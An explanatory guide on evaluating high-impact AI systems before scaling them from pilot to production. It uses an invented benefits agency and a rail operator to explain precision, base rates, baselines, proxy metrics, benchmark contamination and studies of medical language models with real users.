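# Evaluating high-impact AI systems before scaling them from pilot to production

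## What it means to evaluate an AI system before scaling it

Organisations rarely give a new AI system to everyone at once. A hospital tries a diagnostic tool in one department, or a benefits office lets a few caseworkers use a new checking tool for three months, before deciding whether to extend it to everyone else. Evaluating the system before that decision means gathering evidence, under conditions close to ordinary work, about how it will affect staff and the public at full scale.

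A pilot uses a system in real work, on a limited scale and for a limited time, to learn whether to extend it. Production is regular use of the system as part of the organisation's ordinary work. Official sources draw the line between the two differently. US federal agencies must list their AI uses every year, and the White House Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) has separate labels for pilots and deployed systems. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), starts the post-deployment period as soon as a system is in "at least partial working operation", which includes most pilots. The NIST definition better reflects the position of the people whose cases pass through the system, because someone whose payment stops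 during a pilot still loses the payment.

High-impact AI is AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to services. The term comes from OMB's memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), which sets legal duties for such systems. Unlike a tool that books meetings, a tool that ranks job applicants or picks out benefit claims for investigation can qualify, even if a person signs every decision.

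The scaling decision is the decision, taken on evaluation results, to extend, hold, change or end the use of a system.

### A decision that can go either way

An evaluation informs the decision to scale only if its results could change that decision. If the organisation has already signed the contract for the full rollout, or if no pilot result would lead the sponsor to stop, the evaluation is a formality. An easy way to check is to ask the decision-maker, before the pilot starts, to name a result that would make them say no.

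On paper, official guidance allows for an evaluation to end in a decision not to scale. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), part of a voluntary risk framework now under revision, calls for determining whether a system achieves its intended purposes and whether its deployment should proceed. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (January 2025) recommended a "Scan > Pilot > Scale" approach, with robust evaluation and published results at the pilot stage. The Government Digital Service (GDS) then helped departments run a portfolio of such projects. GDS's *The Prime Minister's AI Exemplars programme* (2025) describes a plan to halt underperforming projects quickly and to accept from the outset that some would never reach production.

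*What we learned from the Prime Minister’s AI Exemplars programme* (GDS, 2026), published ten months later, reported that departments could pilot AI well, but that scaling was slow and resource-intensive and teams often had difficulty showing value early on. It cites two successes. AI tools in the probation service had summarised over 150,000 meetings, and a diagnostic fund had supported millions of scans. These figures count use and do not measure how much time probation officers saved, or how much faster patients got their results, compared with the old process. GDS also does not name any project that was stopped because of a poor result.

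A good pilot result does not guarantee that a system will spread. ACT-IAC's *Pilots to Production* (2026), a white paper from a US council of government and industry volunteers, covers technology pilots in general and traces many stalled ones to governance, security approvals and procurement rather than technical faults. But an organisation has to make deliberate arrangements for a bad result to hold up a system that is already paid for. INFORMS's *AI That Actually Ships* (2026), an article by a practitioner, proposes a gate between pilot and production that no project passes without measured value from real users, a named owner and a rehearsed rollback plan. The article reports no data on how well such gates work, but they would at least let an auditor check the decision.

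### Four outcomes and an invented agency

Many high-impact systems make a yes/no prediction, such as whether a scan shows a tumour or an application contains an error. Each prediction has four possible outcomes, and most evaluation measures are ratios between the counts of those outcomes.

The following example and its numbers are invented. A benefits agency receives 10,000 applications a month, of which 800 contain an error worth investigating. The base rate, the share of all cases that have the feature the system looks for, is therefore 8%. Caseworkers currently flag 1,000 applications a month, of which 400 contain such an error. This performance of the existing process is the baseline. A vendor offers a tool with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

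Sensitivity is the share of real errors that the tool flags, or true positives divided by the sum of true positives and false negatives. With 800 errors, a tool with 80% sensitivity finds 640 and misses 160. Specificity is the share of correct applications that the tool does not flag, or true negatives divided by the sum of true negatives and false positives. With 9,200 correct applications, a tool with 90% specificity correctly leaves 8,280 unflagged and wrongly flags 920.

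| Expected monthly count | Caseworkers today | Vendor's tool |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found (true positives) | 400 | 640 |
| Errors missed (false negatives) | 400 | 160 |
| Correct applications wrongly flagged (false positives) | 600 | 920 |
| Correct applications left alone (true negatives) | 8,600 | 8,280 |
| All flagged | 1,000 | 1,560 |
| All not flagged | 9,000 | 8,440 |
| Sensitivity | 50% | 80% |
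| Specificity | 93.5% | 90% |
| Precision | 40% | 41% |

Precision, which medical writers call positive predictive value, is the share of flags that are right: 640 out of 1,560, or 41%. A tool with "80%" and "90%" on its brochure is wrong about most of the people it flags. Nothing has malfunctioned. Correct applications outnumber faulty ones by more than eleven to one, so a tenth of the large group is bigger than four fifths of the small one. In general:

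precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

If the vendor tested the tool on a collection in which half the applications contained errors, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a precision of 89%, compared with 14% at a base rate of 2%. Yousef, Attia and colleagues (2026) give the same warning in *High Time for Pathology AI* about medical test sets with an artificially high share of diseased samples. Researchers can use such sets to measure how well a model separates sick from healthy, but predictive values calculated on them may not apply to routine practice.

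Overall accuracy, the share of all predictions that are right, is misleading here. An agency that flagged nobody would score 92%, higher than the caseworkers' 90% or the tool's 89.2%.

Compared with the caseworkers, the tool finds 240 more errors a month and wrongly flags 320 more people. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on what happens to applicants who are flagged. Suspending a payment does more harm than making a phone call, but the formula is the same for both.

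### The model and the system around it

All the tool's figures so far describe a model, the component that turns an input into an output. But the agency would be scaling a system in its setting of use, which includes the model, the data that feed it, the screen on which flags appear, the caseworkers, the investigation queue and the rules on what happens after a flag.

The difference can eliminate the whole benefit. Suppose the agency still has staff for 1,000 investigations a month, and they take flagged applications in no particular order. At 41% precision they will find about 410 errors, ten more than they find without the tool. The system's sensitivity is then 51%, although the model's is still 80%. To find all 640 errors among the flagged applications, the agency must pay for 560 more investigations a month. If the tool also ranks applications by likelihood of error, the agency can recover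 part of the gain without those extra investigations. A test of the model alone would not show either fact.

*Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, a review of trial designs, describes a deep-learning system for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, that failed in the field in Thailand after showing specialist-level accuracy in a large study of past records. Poor lighting and limited internet bandwidth caused the system to reject images or time out, which disrupted the nurses' work.

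The system being evaluated also includes the behaviour of the staff who use it. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) describes a model that ranks job applicants. Its scores influence recruiters, but so does the order of the list, because recruiters who are short of time may default to the names at the top. An evaluator who looks only at outcomes may credit or blame the model for an effect of workload. This is why NIST wants performance demonstrated in conditions similar to those of deployment. Most testing before release does not meet this standard because, as Rao and colleagues observe, it takes place in controlled environments.

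### From past records to full production

Organisations usually move towards full use in steps. At each step they can learn something they could not learn from the one before, but later steps put more people at risk. The steps need not end in full automation. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026) argue in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* that for many medical uses, having a person review every output may permanently remain the right arrangement.

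The cheapest step is to test the tool on past records. The agency runs it on old applications and compares its flags with what investigators found. This harms nobody and produces the four counts within days. If the records come from other offices or later years than the vendor's training data, the test also shows whether the model works on new cases. But old files record only the errors that somebody caught. In the invented agency, caseworkers miss 400 errors a month, and the files list those applications as correct. The test will count correct flags on those applications as mistakes unless the agency has a sample of old cases rechecked.

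Some evaluators also have staff work through past cases with and without the tool at this step. In a study by Retamero and colleagues, which Yousef and colleagues discuss, three pathologists read 167 images of lymph-node tissue for signs of spreading breast cancer. Their mean sensitivity was 81.2% unaided and 93.2% with AI, and mean review time per slide fell from 129 to 58 seconds. With so few readers, the overall gain in sensitivity was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). Faster slide review also does not necessarily mean that patients get their reports sooner, because many other steps come in between.

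In shadow running, the system works on live cases, but its output is hidden from staff and changes nothing. Hospitals call this a silent trial. It exposes faults that tests on cleaned historical data can miss. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, a review of medical prediction models, lists some: inputs that do not arrive reliably, gaps in the data that change in real time, delays, and more alerts than staff could handle. The agency would learn whether it really gets 1,560 flags a month or 2,500. A shadow run is also a good time to choose the score above which the tool raises a flag. *Artificial intelligence in context* (2025) lists this among the uses of silent trials. A shadow run cannot show how the tool affects decisions, workload or outcomes, because staff do not see the output.

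In a limited pilot, some caseworkers see the tool's output and act on it. The question is now whether the work goes better with the tool than without it, which requires a comparison group, ideally a random one. How often staff agree with the tool is a poor substitute. Poursoltan and colleagues point out that high agreement may reflect sensible reliance or too much of it. Disagreement is also hard to interpret. They cite a study of AI that extracted quality measures from hospital records, in which nearly half the discrepancies between the AI and human reviewers turned out to be human error. Someone therefore has to check the case itself to establish who was right.

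Pilot participants may also be unusual. OMB asks federal agencies to let people opt in and out of a pilot where possible, which is fair to them, but those who stay may differ from those who leave. A pilot's small size is a more serious limit. Suppose the tool causes a serious harm, such as a wrongly cancelled payment that leads to an eviction, once in every 10,000 applications. A three-month pilot covering 1,500 applications has about a 14% chance of including at least one such case. In production, with 10,000 applications a month, the agency should expect one a month.

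Extending the system in stages, office by office or region by region, brings in places the pilot left out, where the applicants, staff and computers may all be different. Offices still waiting can serve as a comparison for those that have begun. As more offices join, this comparison group shrinks, and returning to the old process becomes harder because fewer people still know how to run it.

Only full production shows the whole caseload over many months, including rare harms and slow changes in how people work. Its results are also the hardest to interpret, because the system now affects the outcomes it predicts. If an alert leads doctors to treat a patient in time, the predicted illness never comes, and the model looks less accurate because it helped. Poursoltan and colleagues warn against mistaking this effect for decay. The same problem could arise at the benefits agency. Suppose applicants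 learn which mistakes attract a flag and fill in their forms more carefully, so that the base rate falls from 8% to 4%. Precision then drops from 41% to 25%, though the tool's sensitivity and specificity are unchanged. Deterioration in the tool could produce the same drop. To distinguish the two causes, the agency has to keep investigating a random sample of unflagged applications.

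## Deciding what to measure

An organisation starting a pilot usually has plenty of numbers already, because the software counts logins, prompts and flags, and the vendor charts them. Microsoft's impact report for its Copilot office assistant, for example, includes a total of "Copilot assisted hours". Microsoft calculates this by multiplying employees' actions in Copilot by factors from its own research on Copilot users. A calculator then converts the hours into money at a default rate of $72 an hour. Nobody has timed the organisation's own staff, so the total would be the same even if they spent twice as long correcting Copilot's summaries as the people in Microsoft's research did.

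Microsoft calls the metric a general estimate and warns in its Copilot dashboard guidance that the figure may rise or fall with Copilot use, depending on how a team works. Such figures can help a manager decide who needs a licence, but they are much less useful for deciding whether to scale. Schwartz and Waters (2026) point out in *Real-World AI Evaluation* that internal logs rarely show when people give up on a tool, or how its use affects access, quality or safety. Logs also miss people who are affected by a system but never use it, such as a benefits applicant whose payment stops. When planning the evaluation, the organisation should therefore decide what it needs to know before it looks for data.

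### From worries to a written brief

Holmes and colleagues call this work context specification. It turns the concerns of people in a particular setting where the system is used into constructs, such as over-reliance, which are properties defined clearly enough to observe. Each construct needs at least one indicator, an observable quantity that stands for it.

The example is a hypothetical, publicly owned rail operator with 1,000 employees. It recruits for the safety-critical job of Rail Operations Controller across 20 regions, with many applicants and little time. It plans to use a tool that ranks candidates before interview and includes a chatbot that human resources (HR) staff can question about them.

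The evaluation team first collects the organisation chart, hiring figures, vendor and procurement documents, logs and relevant rules. It also lists the people who will decide on the tool, use it, oversee it or be affected by its results, including the job candidates.

The team then asks these people what matters to them, through interviews, workshops or surveys. A language model can summarise the policies beforehand and suggest topics. But policies describe how hiring is supposed to work, and the team usually has to talk to staff to learn about shortcuts, incentives and time pressure. In the rail example, the team also lets some HR staff try a mock-up of the tool under realistic conditions.

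Next, the team groups the answers into constructs. The first two columns below follow the mapping by Holmes and colleagues. The indicators are illustrations.

| Worry | Construct | Possible indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Does the tool save time or create rework? | Productivity | Staff hours per filled post, including time spent correcting the tool's output |
| Do staff rely on it too much and lose skills? | Over-reliance | Share of deliberately misranked test candidates that staff notice |
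| Does it shift liability to frontline workers? | Accountability | Share of disputed decisions for which the file shows who decided and why |
| Who benefits, and who takes on new risks? | Fairness and equity | Share of qualified applicants in each group who reach an interview |

The team also writes down linking mechanisms, the ways the system's behaviour could lead to an outcome through what people do. A recruiter who reads the chatbot's summary first may be influenced by it when reading the whole application. The ranking may also reward the wrong skills, since a controller has to manage disruption on the railway and the selection criteria may not cover that. Linking mechanisms help the team choose a method. The team can test the ranking criteria on a computer, but it has to watch recruiters at work to see whether the summaries influence them.

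The result is a context brief, a short document that sets out the people involved, the workflow, the constraints, the linking mechanisms and the open questions. For the rail operator, the open questions include how often staff override the ranking and in which direction, whether anyone records the overrides, and whether staff read the summary before the application. The brief also lists decision points, both in daily work, such as accepting, overriding or escalating a ranking, and for the organisation, such as whether to start a pilot. It leaves final metrics and pass marks to the later design of the evaluation.

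### When an indicator is valid

An indicator is valid to the extent that it changes with what it is meant to measure and not for other reasons. Many systems automatically log the override rate, but it is as hard to interpret as the rate at which staff agree with a tool.

The share of wrong flags that caseworkers pass on to investigators, based on an independent check of a sample, is a better indicator of over-reliance than the share of all flags they dismiss. Suppose caseworkers at the invented benefits agency dismiss 10% of flags. The vendor's tool raises 1,560 flags a month, of which 920 are wrong. Even if all 156 dismissed flags were wrong, caseworkers would still pass on 764 wrong flags, or 83% of all the wrong ones. But if 95% of the tool's flags were right, only 78 would be wrong, so at least half of the 156 dismissals would be mistakes, and the same 10% dismissal rate would be a sign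 of too little trust.

*CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2026), a six-stage evaluation framework that begins with context specification, describes how evaluators measure over-reliance on a classroom chatbot. School leaders and teachers worry that people will defer to the chatbot, so the evaluators record how often a teacher checks an AI-written quiz against the required learning outcomes. They then follow the pupils' quiz results to see whether the checking matters. *CIRCLE* also recommends including people who do not use the tool, because its effects can reach them too.

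Schwartz and Waters list further tests of validity: whether the conditions resemble real use, whether the evaluation tracks what happens after the output, and whether the result would hold elsewhere. The agency's new indicator could fail the first test if caseworkers knew which flags somebody would check, because they would probably take more care with those.

### How proxies go wrong

A proxy is an indicator that an organisation uses because the thing it cares about is hard to observe. Most indicators are proxies to some degree, and they do harm when nobody checks whether they track what they are meant to represent.

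Logged activity is the easiest proxy to obtain. California has required companies that test self-driving cars on its roads to report their mileage and their disengagements, the occasions when the automated system stops driving. It is tempting to rank companies by disengagements per mile. But a company that tests on quiet suburban roads could report fewer than one that tests in a city centre, even if their software is equally good. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, describe several ways in which data collected for monitoring or compliance fail as evidence of capability. All of them could occur at the benefits agency:

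- The logged event may not be the property of interest. A count of flags measures activity, and the agency wants to know about errors correctly found.
- A count needs a denominator. An office that wrongly flags 40 people a month is doing better than one that wrongly flags 20 if it handles four times as many applications.
- Results hold for the conditions that produced them. A good record on pensioners' applications is weak evidence about self-employed applicants.
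- A log contains only what somebody chose to capture, so errors that nobody investigated are missing from it.

Evaluation can be difficult even when the denominator is known. Lin and colleagues discuss a study that compared Waymo robotaxis' crashes over 7.14 million driverless miles with benchmarks for human drivers. The mileage made it possible to compare crash rates, but the result still depended on matching the roads and conditions, and Waymo supplied the data. Operators often have the best evidence about their systems, but they also have an interest in the result.

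Under a proposed "evaluation contract", the evaluator first states the claim, then specifies the outcome, denominator, conditions, comparison and access to data that would support it. The order matters because an organisation may be unable to recover information it did not log from the start. The contract is a conceptual proposal based on one industry, and nobody has shown that it improves decisions. Evaluators can still easily check any dashboard against the proposal's four warnings.

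Some companies have gone further and made activity a target, ranking employees by their use of tokens, the small units of text that a language model processes. ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026) reports that costs rose without a similar rise in productivity.

Speed is a more plausible proxy for value, but it can also mislead. The UK Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) used diaries in which staff recorded how long tasks took with Copilot and how long they would have expected them to take without it. Generating images appeared to save 1.5 hours per task. The saving fell to 0.3 hours when the evaluators counted time spent on unused outputs as a loss, and became a loss of half an hour when they did the same for tasks that staff did only because they had Copilot. For data analysis, the saving fell from 2 hours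 to 0.6. The adjustment for new tasks is severe because it gives them no value, and some may have been useful, but the unadjusted figures are clearly too generous.

The diaries also did not show whether faster work was good work. In a small observed test, Copilot users made presentation slides in under 11 minutes, compared with 18 and a half for non-users, but scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 5. Only 11 people took part across four kinds of task, so the accuracy gap is a warning sign, but the test was too small to estimate its size reliably. The department found no robust evidence that the time savings improved productivity. It said it had collected little data on productivity gains because they had not been a key aim of the evaluation. The College of Policing's *Impact evaluation* guidance suggests filling this gap by asking users what they did with the hours they saved.

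User satisfaction can also be a misleading measure of performance. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), researchers varied how a web page presented a chatbot to 162 US workers, who then used it for three tasks. The workers' ratings reflected their expectations more than the chatbot's performance. So a satisfaction survey after a pilot may partly reflect how enthusiastically managers announced the tool.

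Past decisions are perhaps the most dangerous proxy for a high-impact system, because they look like facts. A tool that copied the agency's caseworkers perfectly would score 100% for agreement with the files, but it would still miss 400 of the 800 errors each month and wrongly flag 600 people, as the caseworkers do now. The rail operator's records show how the people it hired performed, but not how those it rejected would have done. Copying past decisions can also copy their bias. Civil Service World's *Evaluation Task Force flags new guidance on AI tools* reports that UK guidance warns of discriminatory predictions by systems trained on data that reflect existing biases. Staff who recheck old applications for the agency should therefore not see the original decisions.

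### Recording the baseline before the pilot

An organisation can measure its baseline properly only while the existing process is running undisturbed. The UK government's *Guidance on the impact evaluation of AI interventions* tells evaluators to document precisely what business as usual involves before the AI is introduced.

The Department for Work and Pensions, which runs much of the UK's benefits system, did not ask staff about their job satisfaction before it gave Copilot to 3,549 office workers. Its report, *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), estimates that users saved 19 minutes a day and rated their job satisfaction about half a point higher than non-users on a seven-point scale. All the outcomes came from surveys, and the licences had gone to volunteers and people nominated by colleagues. The analysts adjusted for job role, grade and keenness on AI, but they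 still could not tell how much of the half-point difference existed before Copilot. A short survey before the trial would have largely answered that question.

Waiting can also make the comparison impossible. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI, tried to repeat an experiment that randomly assigned software developers' tasks to be done with or without AI. By then, many developers did not want to work without it, and 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid having to do them unaided. Those were probably the tasks on which AI helped most, so METR considers its new results very weak evidence about the size of the effect. Caseworkers who have used a tool for a year may be just as reluctant to give it up, or may have lost practice in working without it.

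The benefits agency already knows how many errors its caseworkers find. To calculate their sensitivity, it also needs to know how many they miss among the 9,000 applications a month that they do not flag. If it rechecks a random 500 of these, it should expect to find about 22 errors. With so few, the caseworkers' true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 60%. A sample of 2,000 would narrow this to roughly 45% to 55%, but would cost four times as much, so before it starts, the agency should decide whether it needs the extra precision. It should also record staff hours and payment delays over several months, since one month may be unusual.

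A pilot needs a comparison group as well as a baseline. If a new benefit rule takes effect in the same month as the tool, a before-and-after comparison cannot separate their effects.

### The case for quick, generic metrics

All this takes time, and nobody has shown that context specification leads to better scaling decisions. Holmes and colleagues describe a process but do not test it, and they acknowledge that their invented rail operator cannot replace observations of a real deployment. They also note that many organisations lack the skills to run the process, that internal documents are often incomplete or out of date, and that office politics may limit what people are willing to say. Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that their framework is slower and more expensive than automated benchmarks. Most of the supporting literature also comes from one group of collaborators. Reva Schwartz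 is an author of both papers and of the white paper with Waters.

Generic metrics are cheap to collect, available within days and comparable between systems. The Department for Business and Trade included a standard score for how likely users were to recommend Copilot, to compare Copilot with its other digital services. CDO Magazine reports that NIST will supply common datasets and scoring methods for a testing initiative called AITE, for much the same reason. Shared measures are also harder to rig, because a sponsor who writes the measures for their own project can choose ones it will pass.

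These are good reasons to include a few generic metrics, especially for screening products early on. Such metrics may be enough for a tool that books meetings. But they are a poor basis for scaling high-impact AI, because a generic score doesn't measure how many people this agency would wrongly investigate or how that would affect them. The agency can reduce the risk that its own measures are self-serving by having someone outside the project approve them before the pilot.

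Shared infrastructure might eventually lower the cost. The Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), based at Virginia State University and directed by Schwartz, is building a "testing sandbox" in which large panels of remote participants carry out realistic tasks with commercial AI systems. They report where they ignored the tool, worked around it or gave up. Scripted chatbot sessions run through the same scenarios, so that evaluators can compare ideal use with actual use. A "metrics hub" then groups the results into six families:

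- who uses the system and how much
- how it fits into tasks, including rework and over-reliance
- how well it works for different groups
- signs of risk
- value to the organisation
- wider social effects

Sponsors pay for trials, but Schwartz and Waters write that sponsors have no control over methods or publication. The white paper describes plans, not trial results, and deliberately leaves the exact formulas for later. According to Virginia State University's *FRAME* page, organisations can collaborate on studies that reflect their own sectors. The agency could borrow constructs and scenarios from such a programme, but it would still need to measure its own baseline because FRAME does not use organisations' internal data.

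### A one-page plan for the benefits agency

The purpose of the agency's plan is to inform the scaling decision on the error-checking tool at the end of a three-month pilot.

| Construct | Indicator | Baseline | Data source | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error detection | Share of all real errors that the whole process finds | 50% | Investigation results and a random recheck of unflagged applications | Head of quality |
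| Harm to applicants | Correct applications wrongly flagged, and days of payment delay that follow | 600 a month; measure delays before the pilot | Case files and payment records | Head of applicant services |
| Productivity | Staff hours per error found, including rework | 2.5 investigations per error; time the hours before the pilot | Time study in pilot and comparison offices | Operations manager |
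| Over-reliance | Share of the tool's wrong flags that caseworkers pass on | None before the tool; compare with caseworkers who judge the same applications without seeing the flag | Independent recheck of a sample of flags | Head of training |
| Fairness | Share of correct applications wrongly flagged in each group of applicants | 6.5% overall; measure by group before the pilot | Random recheck, with group data held separately | Equality officer |
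| Accountability | Share of disputed decisions with a named decision-maker and a reason on file | Last year's appeals | Appeal files | Head of legal services |

The fairness row uses one of several possible measures, and that choice needs its own justification. The plan also needs numerical thresholds for action, which the agency should set before it sees any results.

Several rows depend on records that the agency's software may not keep by default: which version of the tool raised a flag, whether the caseworker opened the flag or the application first, and why the caseworker dismissed the flag. Before the first caseworker logs in, the agency should check that the software stores all three.

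## Why benchmark results differ from results in use

A vendor that wants to sell the benefits agency an error-checking tool will probably cite a benchmark score. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers use to compare AI systems outside any particular workplace. Even an honestly reported score can be a poor guide to how the tool will perform once caseworkers use it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on general-purpose AI, calls this problem an "evaluation gap", meaning that results in tests before release do not reliably predict how a system will perform in real use.

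Much of the detailed evidence comes from medicine, where researchers have tested language models with exam questions, simulated patients and members of the public.

### Exams leave out much of the job

MedQA, a popular medical benchmark, consists of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. The question writers have already picked out the facts that matter, but in a clinic, finding those facts is a large part of the work. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1975 study in which doctors diagnosed 80 new patients after only reading the referral letter and taking the patient's history. Their diagnosis matched the final one for 66 of the patients.

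Language models can be good at diagnosis but bad at gathering the facts it requires. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) covers 32 models that had to request clinical information one item at a time. They obtained about 57% of the available diagnostic information in each of the first two rounds. In the third, they obtained only 26%, and several models asked for one or two items before attempting an answer. A multiple-choice exam cannot detect this weakness because it does not require the model to request information.

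Real records are also messier than exam questions. BRIDGE, a benchmark from the US hospital group Mass General Brigham, uses text from health records, case reports and consultations. According to Medical Economics' *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026), top models can score about 92 on medical exams but reached 44.8% on these tasks. Because the tasks and scoring differ, the gap between the two figures doesn't measure how much ability the models lose in a hospital. But the BRIDGE score is much more relevant to a hospital that wants help with its records.

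The benefits agency could make the same mistake. A language model that correctly answers every question about the benefit rules may still fail to detect that the rent on an application differs from the rent in the tenancy agreement.

### When the model has seen the answers

Many benchmarks are public, and developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the web. Test questions and their answers can therefore end up in the training data unintentionally, which researchers call contamination.

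Including a small part of a benchmark in a model's training data can change the ranking. Suppose a model would answer 70% of new questions correctly, but its training data included a fifth of the test questions with their answers. If it reproduces all of those answers, it will score 76% (0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 70%). It will then rank above a better model that was trained on none of the test and answers 74% of new questions correctly.

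Outsiders usually cannot check whether a model was trained on the test questions, because they do not have the training data. Vishwanath and colleagues faced this problem when they submitted a comparison of general-purpose language models with two specialised tools for doctors, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, to *Nature Medicine*. Their first version used 1,000 items from MedQA and HealthBench, a set of health conversations developed by OpenAI. In the *Peer Review File* (2026), one reviewer objected that both benchmarks were public and that the researchers had not checked for contamination. Another pointed out that such a comparison partly measures how new each model is, since the test has had more time to enter a newer model's training data. The researchers agreed that they could not rule out some exposure for any of the models.

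The first reviewer also objected to the scoring, because an OpenAI model was the only judge on an OpenAI benchmark and another OpenAI model did very well on it. The researchers replaced the single judge with a panel of three models from different companies. This reduces the effect of any one judge's bias towards its own company's models but does not remove it, because models from the same three companies were also being tested.

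For a high-impact system, test data may be more likely to leak through the agency itself. If the agency gives a vendor its old applications to tune the tool, and the vendor then reports results on them, those results will overstate how well the tool performs on new applications. The agency can avoid this by withholding some applications for testing, preferably ones that arrived after the vendor finished building the tool.

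### The same model at a different base rate

Even a clean test on the right task can mislead if the cases are unlike those in the setting of use. The simplest difference is in the base rate, here the share of applications with errors. With its 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the vendor's tool flags 80% of faulty applications and 10% of correct ones. Here is what happens when it checks 10,000 applications:

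| | Vendor's test set | The agency | An agency with few errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 8% | 2% |
| Faulty applications | 5,000 | 800 | 200 |
| Right flags (80% of faulty) | 4,000 | 640 | 160 |
| Correct applications | 5,000 | 9,200 | 9,800 |
| Wrong flags (10% of correct) | 500 | 920 | 980 |
| Precision | 89% | 41% | 14% |

The model is identical in all three columns, and only the mix of applications differs.

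The calculation is easier to remember using odds. The tool flags 80% of faulty applications and 10% of correct ones, so a flag multiplies the odds of an error by eight. On the test set, the odds start at 1 to 1 and become 8 to 1, a probability of 89%. At the agency, they start at 8 to 92 and become 64 to 92, a probability of 41%.

To reach 89% precision at the agency without losing sensitivity, the tool would have to wrongly flag no more than 80 people a month instead of 920, which requires a specificity of 99.1%. A vendor who advertises 90% specificity and 89% precision may be telling the truth about both, but only the specificity has any chance of holding at the agency.

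Even that figure may not hold in use. Sensitivity and specificity depend on how hard the cases are, and a vendor's test set may contain mostly obvious errors and clearly correct applications. If the agency's cases are harder to judge, and sensitivity drops to 60% and specificity to 85%, the tool will find 480 errors and wrongly flag 1,380 people, giving a precision of 26%.

The best-known example of a system that did worse outside its developer's own tests is a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a large US supplier of hospital record software, built the model, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They measured how often the model scored a patient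 with sepsis higher than a patient without it. Random guessing would give 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but Wong and colleagues found 0.63.

Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. At the alert setting the team examined, the model missed 67% of these cases, although it raised alerts for 18% of all stays. Only about one alert in eight was correct. The alerts also added little to what doctors were already doing. Among the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged only 183 who had not received antibiotics in time.

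Epic disputed the findings, but the news site STAT reported in 2022 that the company had overhauled the model and was advising hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. The 2021 figures therefore do not describe Epic's current product, but they are still a good reason to test any purchased model on local records before relying on it.

### Users do not follow the test script

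Many benchmarks also leave out the person using the system. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) measured how much difference that person makes. The study randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to four groups. Three groups could consult a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people meant an internet search or their own knowledge.

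Each participant read up to two of ten medical scenarios. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Participants listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the best action for each scenario, and four others had drawn up the lists of relevant conditions. The researchers collected 600 responses per group and gave the scenarios directly to the models as well.

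| Share of cases | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant then names one | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the best action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the best action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

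The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using language models, which implies that a little under half of the control group succeeded. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing an action. Across all groups, about 43% of those choices were right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

The table shows that information was lost at two points. First, participants did not tell the models enough. The researchers read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. Participants mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those 16. Second, participants often failed to use correct suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.2 possible conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions that participants finally listed, 39% were correct, so they were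 only slightly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

Small differences in wording also mattered. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar messages. One received the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Cheaper tests without human participants would not have predicted these results. The researchers gave the models 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions about a condition, while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded in the matching scenario. The researchers also had a language model play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 61% of cases, far more often than real people did. The simulated patients and real people also did well on different scenarios, so an evaluator could not correct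 for the difference by subtracting a fixed amount.

The participants were acting out illnesses, most of them common, and nobody was frightened or in pain. The experiment ran between August and October 2024, and developers have since replaced all three models several times. Bean and colleagues leave open whether better models will help real users or only widen the gap between the models' scores and the users'. Nobody appears to have published a repeat with 2026 models and human participants, so the evidence about current systems is indirect.

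Some evidence suggests that newer models still do too little to draw information out of people. In July 2026, Hua and colleagues gave three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic four scripted conversations that open with a vague message, such as one from a vomiting patient who suspects food poisoning. In 9 of the 12 conversations, the model's first reply included home-care advice, before the patient had answered any questions. None of the models began by asking the vomiting patient about chronic illness or regular medicines. That patient later turns out to have diabetes and to have skipped an insulin injection, a combination that can be fatal.

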